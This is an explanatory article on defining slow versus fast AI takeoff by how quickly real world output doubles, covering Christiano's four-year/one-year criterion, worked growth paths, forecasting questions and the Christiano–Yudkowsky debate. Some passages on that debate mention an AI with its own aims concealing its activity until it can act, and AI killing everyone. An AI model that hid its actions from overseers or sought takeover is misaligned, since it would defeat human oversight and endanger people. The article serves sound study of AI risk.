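# Defining slow and fast AI takeoff by how quickly world output doubles

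## World output, doubling times and the idea of an AI takeoff

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI having modest influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. People who study the risks of advanced AI have argued for well over a decade about how long this transition would last, often meaning different things by "slow" and "fast". Paul Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) proposed an economic test, the doubling criterion. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes without such a four-year doubling before it.

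### What counts as world output

World output, or gross world product (GWP), is the inflation-adjusted value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year. It is the sum of every country's gross domestic product (GDP).

Statisticians count only final goods and services so that they don't count the same thing twice. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $30, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $60, and the baker sells bread to households for $100. The sales total $190, but output is only $100, the value of the bread. The wheat and flour are intermediate goods, which other firms use up in making something else. Adding up what each firm contributes beyond the inputs it buys gives the same total: $30 from the farmer, $30 from the miller and $40 from the baker.

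This affects how AI enters the figures. When a law firm pays a monthly fee for a system that drafts contracts, the fee is an intermediate purchase, like the baker's flour. Real output rises only if the firm then supplies more or better legal services, or if the hours it saves go into producing something else. National accountants treat a new data centre as investment because its owner plans to use it for years. Investment counts as final output in the year of construction, whether or not the AI it runs ever proves useful. According to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026), spending on AI infrastructure was the main reason for a slight improvement in the latest forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The article adds that imports offset the boost to the United States, since a country's GDP covers only what it makes itself.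 This offset doesn't apply to world output, which includes imported chips as part of the output of the countries that made them.

Nominal output is the value of production at the prices of the day. Real output is what remains after statisticians remove the effect of price changes. If a country makes only bread, and bakes 100 loaves at $2 one year and 103 loaves at $2.10 the next, its nominal output rises from $200 to $216.30, or about 8%, while its real output rises by 3%, because there are 3% more loaves. The correction is trivial with one good, but when there are millions of goods, whose prices change at different rates and sometimes collapse, statisticians have to combine them in a price index, and the weights they use can change the estimate of real output considerably.

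A test of takeoff has to use real output. If prices doubled every year, nominal output would double every year even if production stayed the same. Even ordinary inflation makes a large difference. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) gives the IMF's October forecasts for 2026 as 3.1% for world growth and 4.7% for world inflation. At those rates, nominal output would grow by roughly 8% a year and double in about nine years, while real output would take about 23 years to double. The nominal figures are approximate because consumer prices and the prices of everything the world produces do not move exactly together.

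### From growth rates to doubling times

The doubling time is the time output takes to double. If output starts at Y and grows by a fraction g each year, then after T years it stands at Y × (1 + g)^T. Setting that equal to 2Y and taking logarithms gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and growth of 3% means g = 0.03.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years, starting from 100 |
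|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years | 134 |
| 9% | 8 years | 237 |
| 19% | 4 years | 569 |
| 41% | 2 years | about 3,100 |
| 100% | 1 year | 102,400 |

A common shortcut for estimating the doubling time in years is to divide 70 by the annual percentage growth rate. It works for low rates because ln(1 + g) is close to g when g is small. At 3%, it correctly gives 23 years. At 100%, it gives 0.7 years instead of one, so it is too inaccurate to use for the high growth rates in the table, which matter most for takeoff.

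The formula also assumes steady growth, but real economies rarely grow at a constant rate. Output that grows by 10%, 15%, 22% and 30% in successive years doubles in four years, as it would at a constant 19%.

ABC News reports that the IMF expects world growth of 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025, with a recovery to 3.4% in 2027. At those rates, output would double in 20 to 23 years. These rates are close to the recent growth of around 3.3% that Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the IMF's chief economist in April 2026, described as a steady trajectory in remarks accompanying the IMF's *3Q World Economic Outlook* (2026). *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten about the takeoff dispute, uses a doubling time of about 25 years, which corresponds to growth of 2.8%. Differences of this size can come from how countries are weighted. The IMF's headline rate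 weights them by purchasing power, which gives poorer, faster-growing countries more influence than market exchange rates would. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) has a separate table of forecasts weighted by market exchange rates. These differences matter little for the doubling criterion, which concerns growth rates several times higher.

The IMF forecasts growth of 7% this year for India, the fastest of any major economy. At that pace, India's output doubles in about ten years. The world would have to grow faster than that for its output to double in eight years. A four-year doubling would require about six times the present world growth rate. In a one-year doubling, the world would produce twice as much as it had the year before.

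World output has not always grown by about 3% a year. In *Historical economic growth trends*, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, uses the economist J. Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output since prehistory and finds that growth rates have ranged over five orders of magnitude. The early estimates are crude. Growth accelerated over the long run but has slowed over the past half-century, and AI Impacts suggests that population may be one reason. If the earlier acceleration came from a growing population, then doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in how many children people have. That limit might not hold if machines can substitute for human labour.

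### AGI, superintelligence and the speed of takeoff

Researchers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI of that kind, which can do essentially all the cognitive work humans do. Its owners could copy it like other software, without waiting twenty years for each new worker to grow up and train. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Many arguments about takeoff concern the period between AGI and superintelligence, when AI systems might do much of the research that improves AI.

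*AGI is not a milestone* argues that no clear capability threshold has particular significance, and that reaching AGI would have no immediate impact on the world. By the time it appeared, several prominent commentators, including the economist Tyler Cowen, had called OpenAI's o3 model a kind of AGI. Whether or not the essay's wider doubts about AI's economic effects are right, informed people who cannot agree on whether AGI is already here will not agree on when to start timing what follows it.

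In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence and divided it into three classes by length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a fast one is over within days, perhaps minutes.

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, also gives the simple equation Bostrom used to think about which of these would happen:

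rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to make smarter. At first people supply the effort. Beyond a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, most of it comes from the AI itself, so each improvement increases the effort available for the next one. If effort is proportional to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. If recalcitrance instead falls as the system improves, each doubling takes less time than the last. If it rises, doublings take longer, and if it rises steeply enough, the extra effort no longer speeds up progress. The equation can help two people locate a disagreement by comparing how they expect recalcitrance to behave. It does not yield a forecast in years,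 because there is no agreed unit for intelligence or recalcitrance.

Takeoff speed matters to people concerned with AI risk because it determines how long anyone would have to notice a problem and respond. In a slow takeoff, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes it, the world would plainly be in the middle of an AI revolution before the situation became desperate. Researchers could test how systems slightly below human level behave, governments would have time to get involved, and early mistakes would not necessarily be fatal. In a fast takeoff, transformative AI might arrive while conventional wisdom still placed it thirty years away. Work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, would have to be complete beforehand, with no chance of trial and error on the actual systems.

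A slow takeoff also has a drawback in this account, because more companies and governments would be involved, competing in the usual muddled way, and none of them could steer the outcome. A fast takeoff might leave the first developer in sole control, for better or worse. The essay's practical conclusion is that the slower the takeoff one expects, the less one should focus on getting every technical detail right in advance, and the more on building the capacity to influence government and corporate policy.

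Rapid AI progress would also raise problems that have little to do with AI systems disobeying people, and would leave little time to solve them. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists some, such as what rights digital beings should have and who gets the resources of outer space, and warns that they would need answers far faster than existing institutions can normally produce them. Four years, the length of an American presidential term, is enough time to pass laws and perhaps to repair a bad one, but hardly enough for most countries to ratify a treaty. Governments could do almost nothing in a few days.

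Bostrom's classes were a poor guide for planning of this sort. A takeoff of three weeks falls between two of them. A more serious problem is that the length of a takeoff depends on when one starts counting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who defended a very rapid takeoff in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, thought the process could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years depending on the starting point, so his forecast fits both the fast class and the moderate one. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who checked Christiano's test against economic history and later argued against defining takeoff by economic growth at all, described the usual criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred as generally ambiguous. Some people also used "fast" and "slow" to describe something other than duration. Christiano opens his essay by contrasting a breakthrough inside a small group,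 which he labels fast takeoff, with a continuous acceleration spread more widely. These differ in shape and in who is involved, but a continuous process can still be quick.

Using world output avoids some of these problems, because statistical agencies already measure it and nobody has to decide which system was the first AGI before starting to count. But it also changed the meaning of "slow". World output could double over four years, then double again within one, with both doublings complete well within a decade. A takeoff of that length is moderate by Bostrom's definition, which uses calendar time, but slow by Christiano's test, even though it would be far faster than any economic change that people now alive have seen.

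## The four-year and one-year doubling criterion, stated exactly

Christiano wrote his criterion as a forecast. In the passage Kokotajlo quotes in his historical check, Christiano predicted that world output would double over "a complete 4 year interval" before it first doubled within a single year. He added in brackets that "we'll see an 8 year doubling before a 2 year doubling, etc." People who expect a slow takeoff think this forecast will come true, unlike those who expect a fast one.

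Researchers have since used the forecast as a definition. A definition has to cover more situations than a forecast does, including some that Christiano probably didn't have in mind. This definition also depends heavily on the word "before".

### What "before" has to mean

An interval has a beginning and an end, so "before" is ambiguous. The four-year doubling might have to end before the one-year doubling begins, or only before the one-year doubling ends.

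Kokotajlo did not allow the four-year and one-year doublings to overlap. For each period in which world output doubled in n years, he checked whether output had already doubled in 4n years or less before that period began. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he again put the four-year doubling "before the start of the first 1-year GWP doubling". Christiano's word "complete" also suggests that the four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling starts.

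In symbols, let Y(t) be real world output at time t, and let t₁ be the earliest time from which output doubles within a year, so that Y(t₁ + 1) ≥ 2Y(t₁). Takeoff is slow if there is some time s for which

Y(s + 4) ≥ 2Y(s) and s + 4 ≤ t₁.

If growth has been speeding up all along, output grew faster in the four years just before t₁ than in any earlier four-year period, so we only need to check whether Y(t₁) is at least twice Y(t₁ − 4).

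If the four-year and one-year intervals could overlap, any economy whose output keeps rising would meet the criterion for a slow takeoff. Output doubles in the first one-year doubling and also grows in the three years before it, so it more than doubles over those four years. A four-year doubling is therefore complete slightly before the one-year doubling ends. For example, suppose that world output grows at 3% a year for centuries and then, without accelerating beforehand, doubles in a single year. If growth is even within that year, a four-year doubling is complete about seven weeks before the year ends. Such an abrupt change shouldn't count as a slow takeoff, so the criterion should require that the intervals not overlap.

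The ambiguity has caused trouble in at least one forecasting question. Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts, has asked its users about both of Christiano's claims. *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) keeps his wording. *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) compares when the two doublings finish, which, taken literally, allows them to overlap. Forecasters gave the second question a probability of 61%. That could reflect how sharply they expect growth to accelerate, or little more than how likely they think it is that growth will ever become fast enough for the question to matter.

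### Two growth paths put through the test

Both invented paths below start with world output at 100 and reach their first one-year doubling in year 7. Output grows evenly within each year.

| Year | Path A: growth | Path A: output at year's end | Path B: growth | Path B: output at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 104 | 4% | 104 |
| 2 | 6% | 110 | 5% | 109 |
| 3 | 10% | 121 | 7% | 117 |
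| 4 | 16% | 141 | 10% | 129 |
| 5 | 25% | 176 | 16% | 149 |
| 6 | 40% | 246 | 30% | 194 |
| 7 | 100% | 492 | 100% | 388 |

The verdict depends on years 3 to 6. On path A, output rises from 110 to 246 in those four years, which is more than a doubling, so takeoff is slow. On path B it rises from 109 to 194, or by about 77%. No earlier four years on path B did better, so takeoff is fast. (If overlap counted, path B would pass about ten weeks into year 7.)

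Path B would still give people plenty of warning. World growth reaches 10% in year 4, about three times its present rate, and 30% in year 6. The criterion puts Path B in the same class as a path where growth stays at 3% until the final year, although governments would have a much better chance to react on Path B.

Many predictions of a fast takeoff may describe something like path B. In a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a writer who appears to be Christiano said that he had raised his probability of a fast takeoff by this criterion from 30% to between 40% and 50%. He put almost all of that probability on worlds close to the boundary, and gave less than 10% to much more abrupt scenarios. He had moved further from Yudkowsky's position on the abrupt scenarios, though anyone who saw only the overall probability would think he had moved a long way towards it.

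### How much acceleration the criterion allows

The criterion limits how sharply growth can accelerate before takeoff counts as fast. That limit depends on whether growth speeds up with the size of the economy or with time. The derivations below use only the definition and do not come from a published source.

Growth might rise with the size of the economy if there is a feedback loop like the one that the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy describes, in which new ideas raise output, higher output pays for more AI systems, and those systems produce more ideas. Suppose that the growth rate is proportional to output raised to some power B, so that

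dY/dt = aY^(1+B)

where a is a constant and B is greater than zero. Integrating from Y to 2Y gives the time that output takes to double:

T = (1 − 2^(−B)) / (aB × Y^B)

Halving output from Y to Y/2 divides the denominator by 2^B, so the doubling takes 2^B times as long. If one doubling takes a year, the doubling just before it took 2^B years, which is four years or less when B is at most 2.

With B = 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, and successive doublings take 8, 4, 2 and 1 years. With B = 2, they take 64, 16, 4 and 1 years, which is exactly on the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. With B = 3, an eight-year doubling is followed immediately by a one-year doubling, so takeoff is fast.

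Alternatively, growth might speed up by the calendar, with the growth rate multiplied by some number k each year however large the economy is. It helps to measure growth in logarithms, because then the growth of successive years adds up. A doubling is ln 2 of growth. If output grows by ln 2 in the doubling year, it grew by ln 2 / k in the year before, ln 2 / k² in the year before that, and so on. The four years before the doubling year add up to a doubling of their own if

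1/k + 1/k² + 1/k³ + 1/k⁴ ≥ 1

Writing x for 1/k, the boundary is where x + x² + x³ + x⁴ = 1. Multiplying x⁴ + x³ + x² + x − 1 by (x − 1) turns this into

x⁵ − 2x + 1 = 0

The multiplication introduces an extraneous solution at x = 1, where the growth rate is constant. The other positive solution is x ≈ 0.519, so k is about 1.93. Takeoff is slow if the growth rate is multiplied by at most k each year. A growth rate that exactly doubles every year narrowly fails this criterion, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 is 15/16, which is less than 1.

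The next table starts each kind of path at the moment when output is growing at a pace of 3% a year.

| How growth accelerates | Output multiplied, in the four years before the first one-year doubling, by | Years from 3% growth to the end of that doubling | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| With output, B = 1 | 3.0 | 32.8 | Slow |
| With output, B = 2 | 2.0 | 16.6 | Slow (on the boundary) |
| With output, B = 3 | 1.65 | 11.1 | Fast |
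| With time, k = 1.5 | 3.0 | 8.3 | Slow |
| With time, k ≈ 1.93 | 2.0 | 5.3 | Slow (on the boundary) |
| With time, k = 2 | 1.9 | 5.0 | Fast |

At k ≈ 1.93, the world goes from 3% growth to the end of its first one-year doubling in a little over five years, with the four-year doubling beginning about three months in. This path counts as slow, and the path with B = 3 counts as fast even though it takes more than twice as long. The criterion measures how sharply growth picks up just before the first one-year doubling, so someone who wants to know how many years there will be to prepare needs a separate estimate.

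Christiano's "Similarly" suggests that the eight-year and two-year version is the same claim on a longer timescale. This is true if growth depends on the size of the economy, because each doubling then takes 2^B times as long as the next, and the same condition, B ≤ 2, decides whether each version holds. But if the growth rate is multiplied by k each year, it is multiplied by k² every two years. The eight-year doubling then comes first only if k² is at most 1.93, which means k is at most about 1.39. A growth rate that rises by half every year therefore meets the four-year and one-year criterion but not the eight-year and two-year one.

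Path A also counts as slow under one pair of numbers and fast under the other. Its first two-year doubling starts a little over a quarter of the way through year 5. If growth was 3% a year before the path began, output at that point is only about 1.7 times its level eight years earlier. Anyone citing Christiano's definition should therefore say which pair they mean, though the one-year version is the usual choice.

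Total output can also accelerate when AI production grows at a constant rate but much faster than everything else. The reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives an example where AI can replace people perfectly, so world output is what humans produce plus what AI produces, and AI output triples every year. If humans and AI each produce 100, the total is 200, and a year later it is 100 + 300 = 400, which is the first one-year doubling. Four years before that doubling began, AI was producing only about 1.2, so the total was about 101. Growth from 101 to 200 is just short of a doubling, but ordinary growth in human output over the same four years makes up the difference, so takeoff is slow.

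If AI output quadrupled every year instead, a one-year doubling could begin when AI output was only 50, because total output would rise from 150 to 300. Ignoring growth in human output, total output would have risen by only about half in the previous four years, so takeoff would be fast. The reply puts the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff at AI output roughly tripling each year. If human output grows by 3% a year, the dividing line is a yearly growth factor of about 3.2. This calculation treats AI and human work as interchangeable, an assumption questioned later in the reply.

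### Cases with no verdict or an odd one

Suppose AI raises world growth to 20% a year and it stays there. Output then doubles about every 3.8 years, but never within one year. Christiano's sentence seems to have come true as a forecast, since a four-year doubling happened and no one-year doubling came before it, but it is incomplete as a definition because there is no first one-year doubling. If growth instead stays at 3% forever, the forecast is false, but it would be absurd to conclude that takeoff was fast. It is therefore sensible to use the criterion to classify takeoff as slow or fast only after a one-year doubling has happened.

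Forecasters may already be applying that rule. About 220 of them gave the Metaculus question in Christiano's wording a probability of 57%. In another Metaculus question, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, WilliamKiely (2020) asked only whether any four-year doubling would happen before 2050, and 92 forecasters put that at 43%. Both questions were due to resolve at the start of 2050. Takeoff cannot be slow without a four-year doubling, so if both figures cover the same period, the 57% should be no higher than the 43%. The forecasters who gave 57% may have been assuming that a one-year doubling will come eventually, or looking beyond 2050. The two groups may also just disagree.

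Recovery from a collapse in world output can determine whether takeoff counts as fast or slow, even if AI played no part in it. If a war cut output from 100 to 45 and it recovered to 90 within a year, that would be a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it, so it would count as a fast takeoff. If output instead fell to 50 and took four years to return to 100, that would be a four-year doubling, and any later takeoff would count as slow however abrupt it was.

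Growth that only recovers lost output should not count toward a doubling. A question listed beside Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow by at* (2020) asks when real GDP will first exceed 130% of "its highest level from any previous year". Applied to the doubling criterion, this wording would require output to reach twice its previous record within four years, and later twice its new record within one year.

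The criterion also gives an odd result when a long pause follows a four-year doubling. Suppose output doubles between 2031 and 2035, stagnates for fifty years, and then doubles in a single year without warning. This counts as a slow takeoff because the four-year doubling came first, even though that doubling would not have helped people in 2085 prepare for the next one.

Kokotajlo's historical check shows that the result can depend on whether the slower doubling must come immediately before the faster one. World output doubled in the three centuries after 1300, so he looked for an earlier doubling that took 1,200 years or less. Output did not double in the 1,200 years up to 1300, and it fell between 1100 and 1300. But it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, so he did not count the period as an exception, though he noted that it was perhaps a different kind of case. The period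 would have failed if the slower doubling had to come immediately before the faster one. Christiano's wording does not require this, and if it did, a brief recession just before the one-year doubling could make a slow takeoff count as fast.

The criterion is harder to apply if humans go extinct. In a written exchange about it (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky said he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone within seconds. He was willing to count machines consuming the solar system over a few days as the first one-year doubling, and on that basis was confident that no four-year doubling would come first, which would make the takeoff fast. But it is unclear how to value things that no person buys or uses. If the machines' activity doesn't count, output falls to zero and the one-year doubling never comes. Yudkowsky's scenario, probably the most extreme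 takeoff anyone in the debate has described, would then be neither fast nor slow under the criterion.

The same events can count as a slow takeoff by one measure of output and a fast one by another. According to the reply that works through the tripling case, this is fairly likely, because the result would depend on how much value accountants gave to AI research compared with other intellectual work.

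The criterion concerns only the order of the two doublings, not their dates. A four-year doubling that began in 2030 would count the same as one that began in 2130. Christiano's sentence also doesn't mention AI, so a boom caused by cheap fusion power would be judged the same way. The criterion doesn't specify how capable AI is at any stage either. The four-year doubling might come from thousands of specialised systems, or from AGI that companies were slow to install.

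The order of events determines when people would find out which kind of takeoff they were in. If output doubles over four years, and another year then passes without output ever having doubled within a single year, any takeoff that follows will be slow, even if the first one-year doubling is decades away. The extra year rules out a one-year doubling that was already under way when the four-year doubling finished, as on path B. Nobody could confirm a fast takeoff from the figures until world output had already doubled within a year.

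## The argument that useful AI will transform the economy before decisive AI arrives

Christiano based his forecast on the idea that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. Developers want their systems to be useful, so usefulness should rise fairly smoothly from one system to the next, and the slightly worse AI should have nearly as large an effect on the world. He considered world output a good indicator of such effects, including military ones. He therefore expected merely very powerful AI to raise world growth to perhaps 50% a year before anything raised it to 100%. He thought the gap would probably be years, rather than months or decades.

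A two-year gap is enough to meet the doubling criterion, because two years of 50% growth multiply output by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If the gap is only one year, output must also have grown by a third over the previous three years, which requires growth of about 10% a year.

Yudkowsky answered the essay section by section in 2021 and then argued with its author directly. His general complaint, in Yudkowsky and Christiano, was that the essay takes smooth progress as the default and examines only whether each argument against it is conclusive. Someone could also write an essay that takes a fast takeoff as the default and finds all the arguments for a slow one inconclusive.

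### Slower takeoff means faster progress

Christiano argues that a slower takeoff means AI has larger effects earlier. Suppose two people agree that superintelligence will arrive in 2045. One expects a fast takeoff, in which weaker systems matter little and growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth in between. The other expects a slow takeoff, in which AI has already doubled the size of the economy by 2045. The second person expects more change before superintelligence arrives, so "slow takeoff" does not mean a few calm decades.

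Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to come later, so they may expect the large effects of AI later than he does. The slogan is true if we hold the date of superintelligence fixed, but the date is part of the disagreement. In the reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano also connects takeoff speed to timelines. By extrapolating current growth for five to ten years, he can easily imagine AI adding trillions of dollars of value before it becomes superintelligent. He suspects that people who can't imagine this mostly can't imagine transformative AI arriving in the 2030s rather than the 2020s.

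He also expected that the upheaval would probably have people freaking out before incredibly powerful AI emerged. Yudkowsky doubted that this would help much. He pointed out that during the Covid pandemic, drug regulators continued to work slowly, and rich countries lost interest in building more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed.

### Chimpanzees, humans and the slightly worse AI

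Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come before a decisive one. He notes that an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical at the University of Chicago, there was a pile that was almost critical. But he rejects the inference that a slightly worse system will have only a slightly smaller effect. He argues that an AI could contain 19 of the 20 ideas that a decisive system needs and have far less than 95% of its impact. Similarly, nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that had nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

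His main example is the chimpanzee, which he thinks has at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have. Yet chimpanzees have far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. If the last AI before the decisive one is like a chimpanzee, it won't double the world economy. Christiano considered this the best argument for a fast takeoff.

He replied that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that the ability to build a technological civilisation was largely a side effect. A trait can change abruptly when nothing is optimising it, in human technology as well as in evolution. AI developers will optimise for usefulness throughout, so AI at the chimpanzee stage will be much more useful than a chimpanzee.

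*Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates two claims in this reply. The first is that humans would have risen much less abruptly if evolution had always selected for the ability to accumulate culture, and the second is that AI developers will keep pursuing whatever makes their systems more capable. A commenter on the paper thinks there probably were simple changes that would have greatly improved chimpanzees, and that the important question is whether developers would overlook the equivalent changes to AI. If developers find these changes early, the first systems to benefit will still be weak in other ways, so the jump in capability will be modest. Christiano made a similar point about universality, the ability to keep learning until one can do almost anything. If universality is very useful, designers will accept higher costs or slower systems to get it as soon as possible.

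Yudkowsky found it plausible that the first general AI would be cruder than a chimpanzee's brain. But a few genetic changes to an ape produced a creature that could eventually build spaceships, so small changes to a mind can bring very broad new abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for. Developers can also give a promising system a hundred times more computing power, which evolution could not do for a brain. Christiano's reply gives a good reason to expect useful AI before decisive AI, but it doesn't establish that the useful AI will have four years to double the economy before someone scales it up into decisive AI.

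### Missing insights and early profits

A fast takeoff could also happen if AI lacks one key insight, which Christiano called the "secret sauce", and becomes enormously more powerful when someone finds it. He thought this had rarely happened in the history of technology, and that progress in AI had depended relatively little on such insights. When he asked for the best historical examples, Yudkowsky offered fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's systems for playing Go and predicting protein shapes.

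Christiano attributed AlphaGo's sudden improvement over earlier Go programs to an increase in investment. Individual programmers had written the best Go programs until a large laboratory took an interest, and even then the jump was worth only a few years of ordinary progress. He expected research spending to be in the trillions of dollars by the time AI was close to transforming the world, which would leave few large improvements that a newcomer could make cheaply. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if $1 trillion were spent in a single year after only $100 billion in all of history before it.

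Investors' incentives support the same conclusion. Christiano argued that if someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform it, because the investors would earn six months of "absurd profits". The same reasoning should apply to military power, since a rival could have spent less, earlier, to gain an advantage large enough to seize what the later developer had.

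Yudkowsky objected that this assumes developers can control the most capable systems they know how to build. Sensible developers who couldn't control such a system would hold it back and earn no profits from it. An AI with its own aims might also wait to act until it could hide everything it was doing, rather than only 95%. In either case, a small improvement in ability could produce a large change in behaviour, with little sign in economic output beforehand. That weakens the premise that output is a good barometer, and Kokotajlo also rejects that premise.

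### How quickly the economy could adopt it

Companies take years to adopt a new technology, so decisive AI might arrive before earlier systems have been widely adopted. Christiano answered that current AI is slow to deploy, powerful AI will be fast to deploy, and systems in between will take an intermediate amount of time.

Yudkowsky thinks much of the delay is legal and bureaucratic, and that smarter AI won't shorten it until AI is powerful enough to get around governments. He says researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and spend the rest of the time getting permission to sell it. Governments that wanted to double output could already allow more housing and open their borders. Perfect machine translation wouldn't change this, because language is only one of the barriers to trade and migration.

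Christiano replied by listing things the world could build more of, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might refuse to allow this, but he thought it unlikely that they all would. A commenter on Eli Dourado's essay *Heretical thoughts on AI* adds that restrictions that survive when growth is 2% or 3% probably won't survive when it is 20% or 30%, because countries that keep them will see themselves falling behind. This explains how rapid growth could spread once it had begun somewhere, but not how the first country would reach 20%, or why it would do so years before someone built decisive AI.

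Christiano conceded part of the point. He thinks a hard takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or can't, for reasons unrelated to its capabilities, and then one day become willing. But his argument does not require every workplace to adopt AI. In his scenario, Google and its peers grow to 10–20% of the American economy. Google alone made up about 1% in 2021.

### Self-improvement

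AI that improves itself could in principle pass through the useful stage too quickly to transform the economy. Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered with the analogy of a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny change in the pile can turn a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, a chain that starts with one neutron produces an average of about 1,000 in total and dies out. At 1.001, the average number of neutrons doubles about every 690 generations.

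Christiano responded that people are already improving AI, and that at some point AI will make the whole research effort, humans included, twice as productive. It might take another six months to double productivity again, then three months. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was improving things about as fast as they were, and asked why it would do so only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds. The chain reaction analogy does not settle how quickly AI would improve, because the reaction in a nuclear pile that has just passed the threshold grows by only 0.1% per generation. Its speed in calendar time depends on how long a generation lasts, and nobody knows whether a generation of AI research is closer to an hour or a year.

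Christiano expected AI's output to catch up with people's in every line of work. He guessed that from then on, AI's impact would take about a year to double, rather than weeks.

### The arithmetic of the crossover

Even if all these premises are right, takeoff might not be slow by the doubling criterion. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually but have little effect on total output until just before it became transformative. Its author found it hard to draw a plausible curve on which world output doubled in four years before it doubled in one year.

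The writer of the reply refers to the 2018 essay as his own, so he is almost certainly Christiano. He answers with the simple sum already described, human output plus AI output. (He calls it a model of perfect complements at one point, but he means perfect substitutes.) Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output is multiplied by r each year. If AI output is a when the first one-year doubling begins, then

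100 + ra = 2(100 + a), so a = 100 / (r − 2)

This gives the same starting points as before, 100 for tripling and 50 for quadrupling. The table shows both paths over the four years before the doubling.

| Years until the one-year doubling begins | AI output triples: total output | Growth over the next year | AI output quadruples: total output | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 101.2 | 2% | 100.2 | 1% |
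| 3 | 103.7 | 7% | 100.8 | 2% |
| 2 | 111.1 | 20% | 103.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 133.3 | 50% | 112.5 | 33% |
| 0 | 200 | 100% | 150 | 100% |

Over those four years, total output grows by a factor of 1.98 if AI output triples each year and by a factor of 1.50 if it quadruples. If human output also grows by 3% a year, the factors are 2.19 and 1.67. Only the tripling case counts as a slow takeoff, although neither case involves a sudden breakthrough.

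The post is therefore right that gradual progress in AI can produce a fast takeoff by this criterion. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. But ordinary exponential growth in AI output can produce a slow takeoff if it isn't too rapid, so a slow takeoff doesn't require a strangely shaped curve. The post's intuition about timing is right in both cases, since AI adds almost nothing to total output four years before the first one-year doubling.

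On the tripling path, growth goes from 50% to 100% in one year. Christiano predicted in his essay that this would take years. For it to take two years in this model, AI output must grow by a factor of no more than about 2.3 a year. Takeoff can therefore be slow by his criterion even when growth accelerates more sharply than he expected.

If total output is the sum of AI and human output, and AI output only doubles every year, total output never doubles in a single year, because human output does not double with it. In a follow-up comment on the post, the commenter overlooks this and makes two assumptions that contradict each other, that AI's economic value doubles annually and that AI takes world output from $100 trillion to $200 trillion in 2033. The commenter concludes that this roughly fits a slow takeoff.

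### What the simple sum leaves out

Christiano thought that the output of general AI was already more than tripling each year when he wrote the reply. If that rate continued, the simple model would imply a fast takeoff. But he expected a significantly slower one, mainly because of what economists call complementarity, which means that people and AI can produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone.

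Total output can be much larger if people and AI complement each other. Suppose that it is H + A + 2√(HA), where H is what people could produce without AI and A is what AI could produce without people. If both are 100, together they produce 400, instead of the 200 they would produce separately. With H constant, A could grow by a factor of up to about 5.6 a year and takeoff would still be slow, whereas under simple addition the limit is just under 3. The limit is higher because AI starts to raise total output while it is still much less productive than people, which spreads the acceleration over more years. This formula was chosen for easy arithmetic, and nobody knows how strong the real effect will be.

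One source of complementarity is that AI may be able to do short tasks much earlier than long ones, leaving people to plan and check the work. Christiano gave perhaps a 30% chance that this alone would make takeoff unambiguously slow. Another commenter on the post thinks complementarity is low enough to ignore, citing Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a whole job can go when only part of it speeds up. He adds that if he is wrong, a slow takeoff is likely.

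Complementarity between people and AI might also cause a sudden jump when people leave a process entirely and stop slowing it down. Christiano's 2018 essay argued that people would by then contribute only modestly, so removing them would change little. Yudkowsky thought this poorly described how cars replaced horses, or how computers stopped needing human help at Go.

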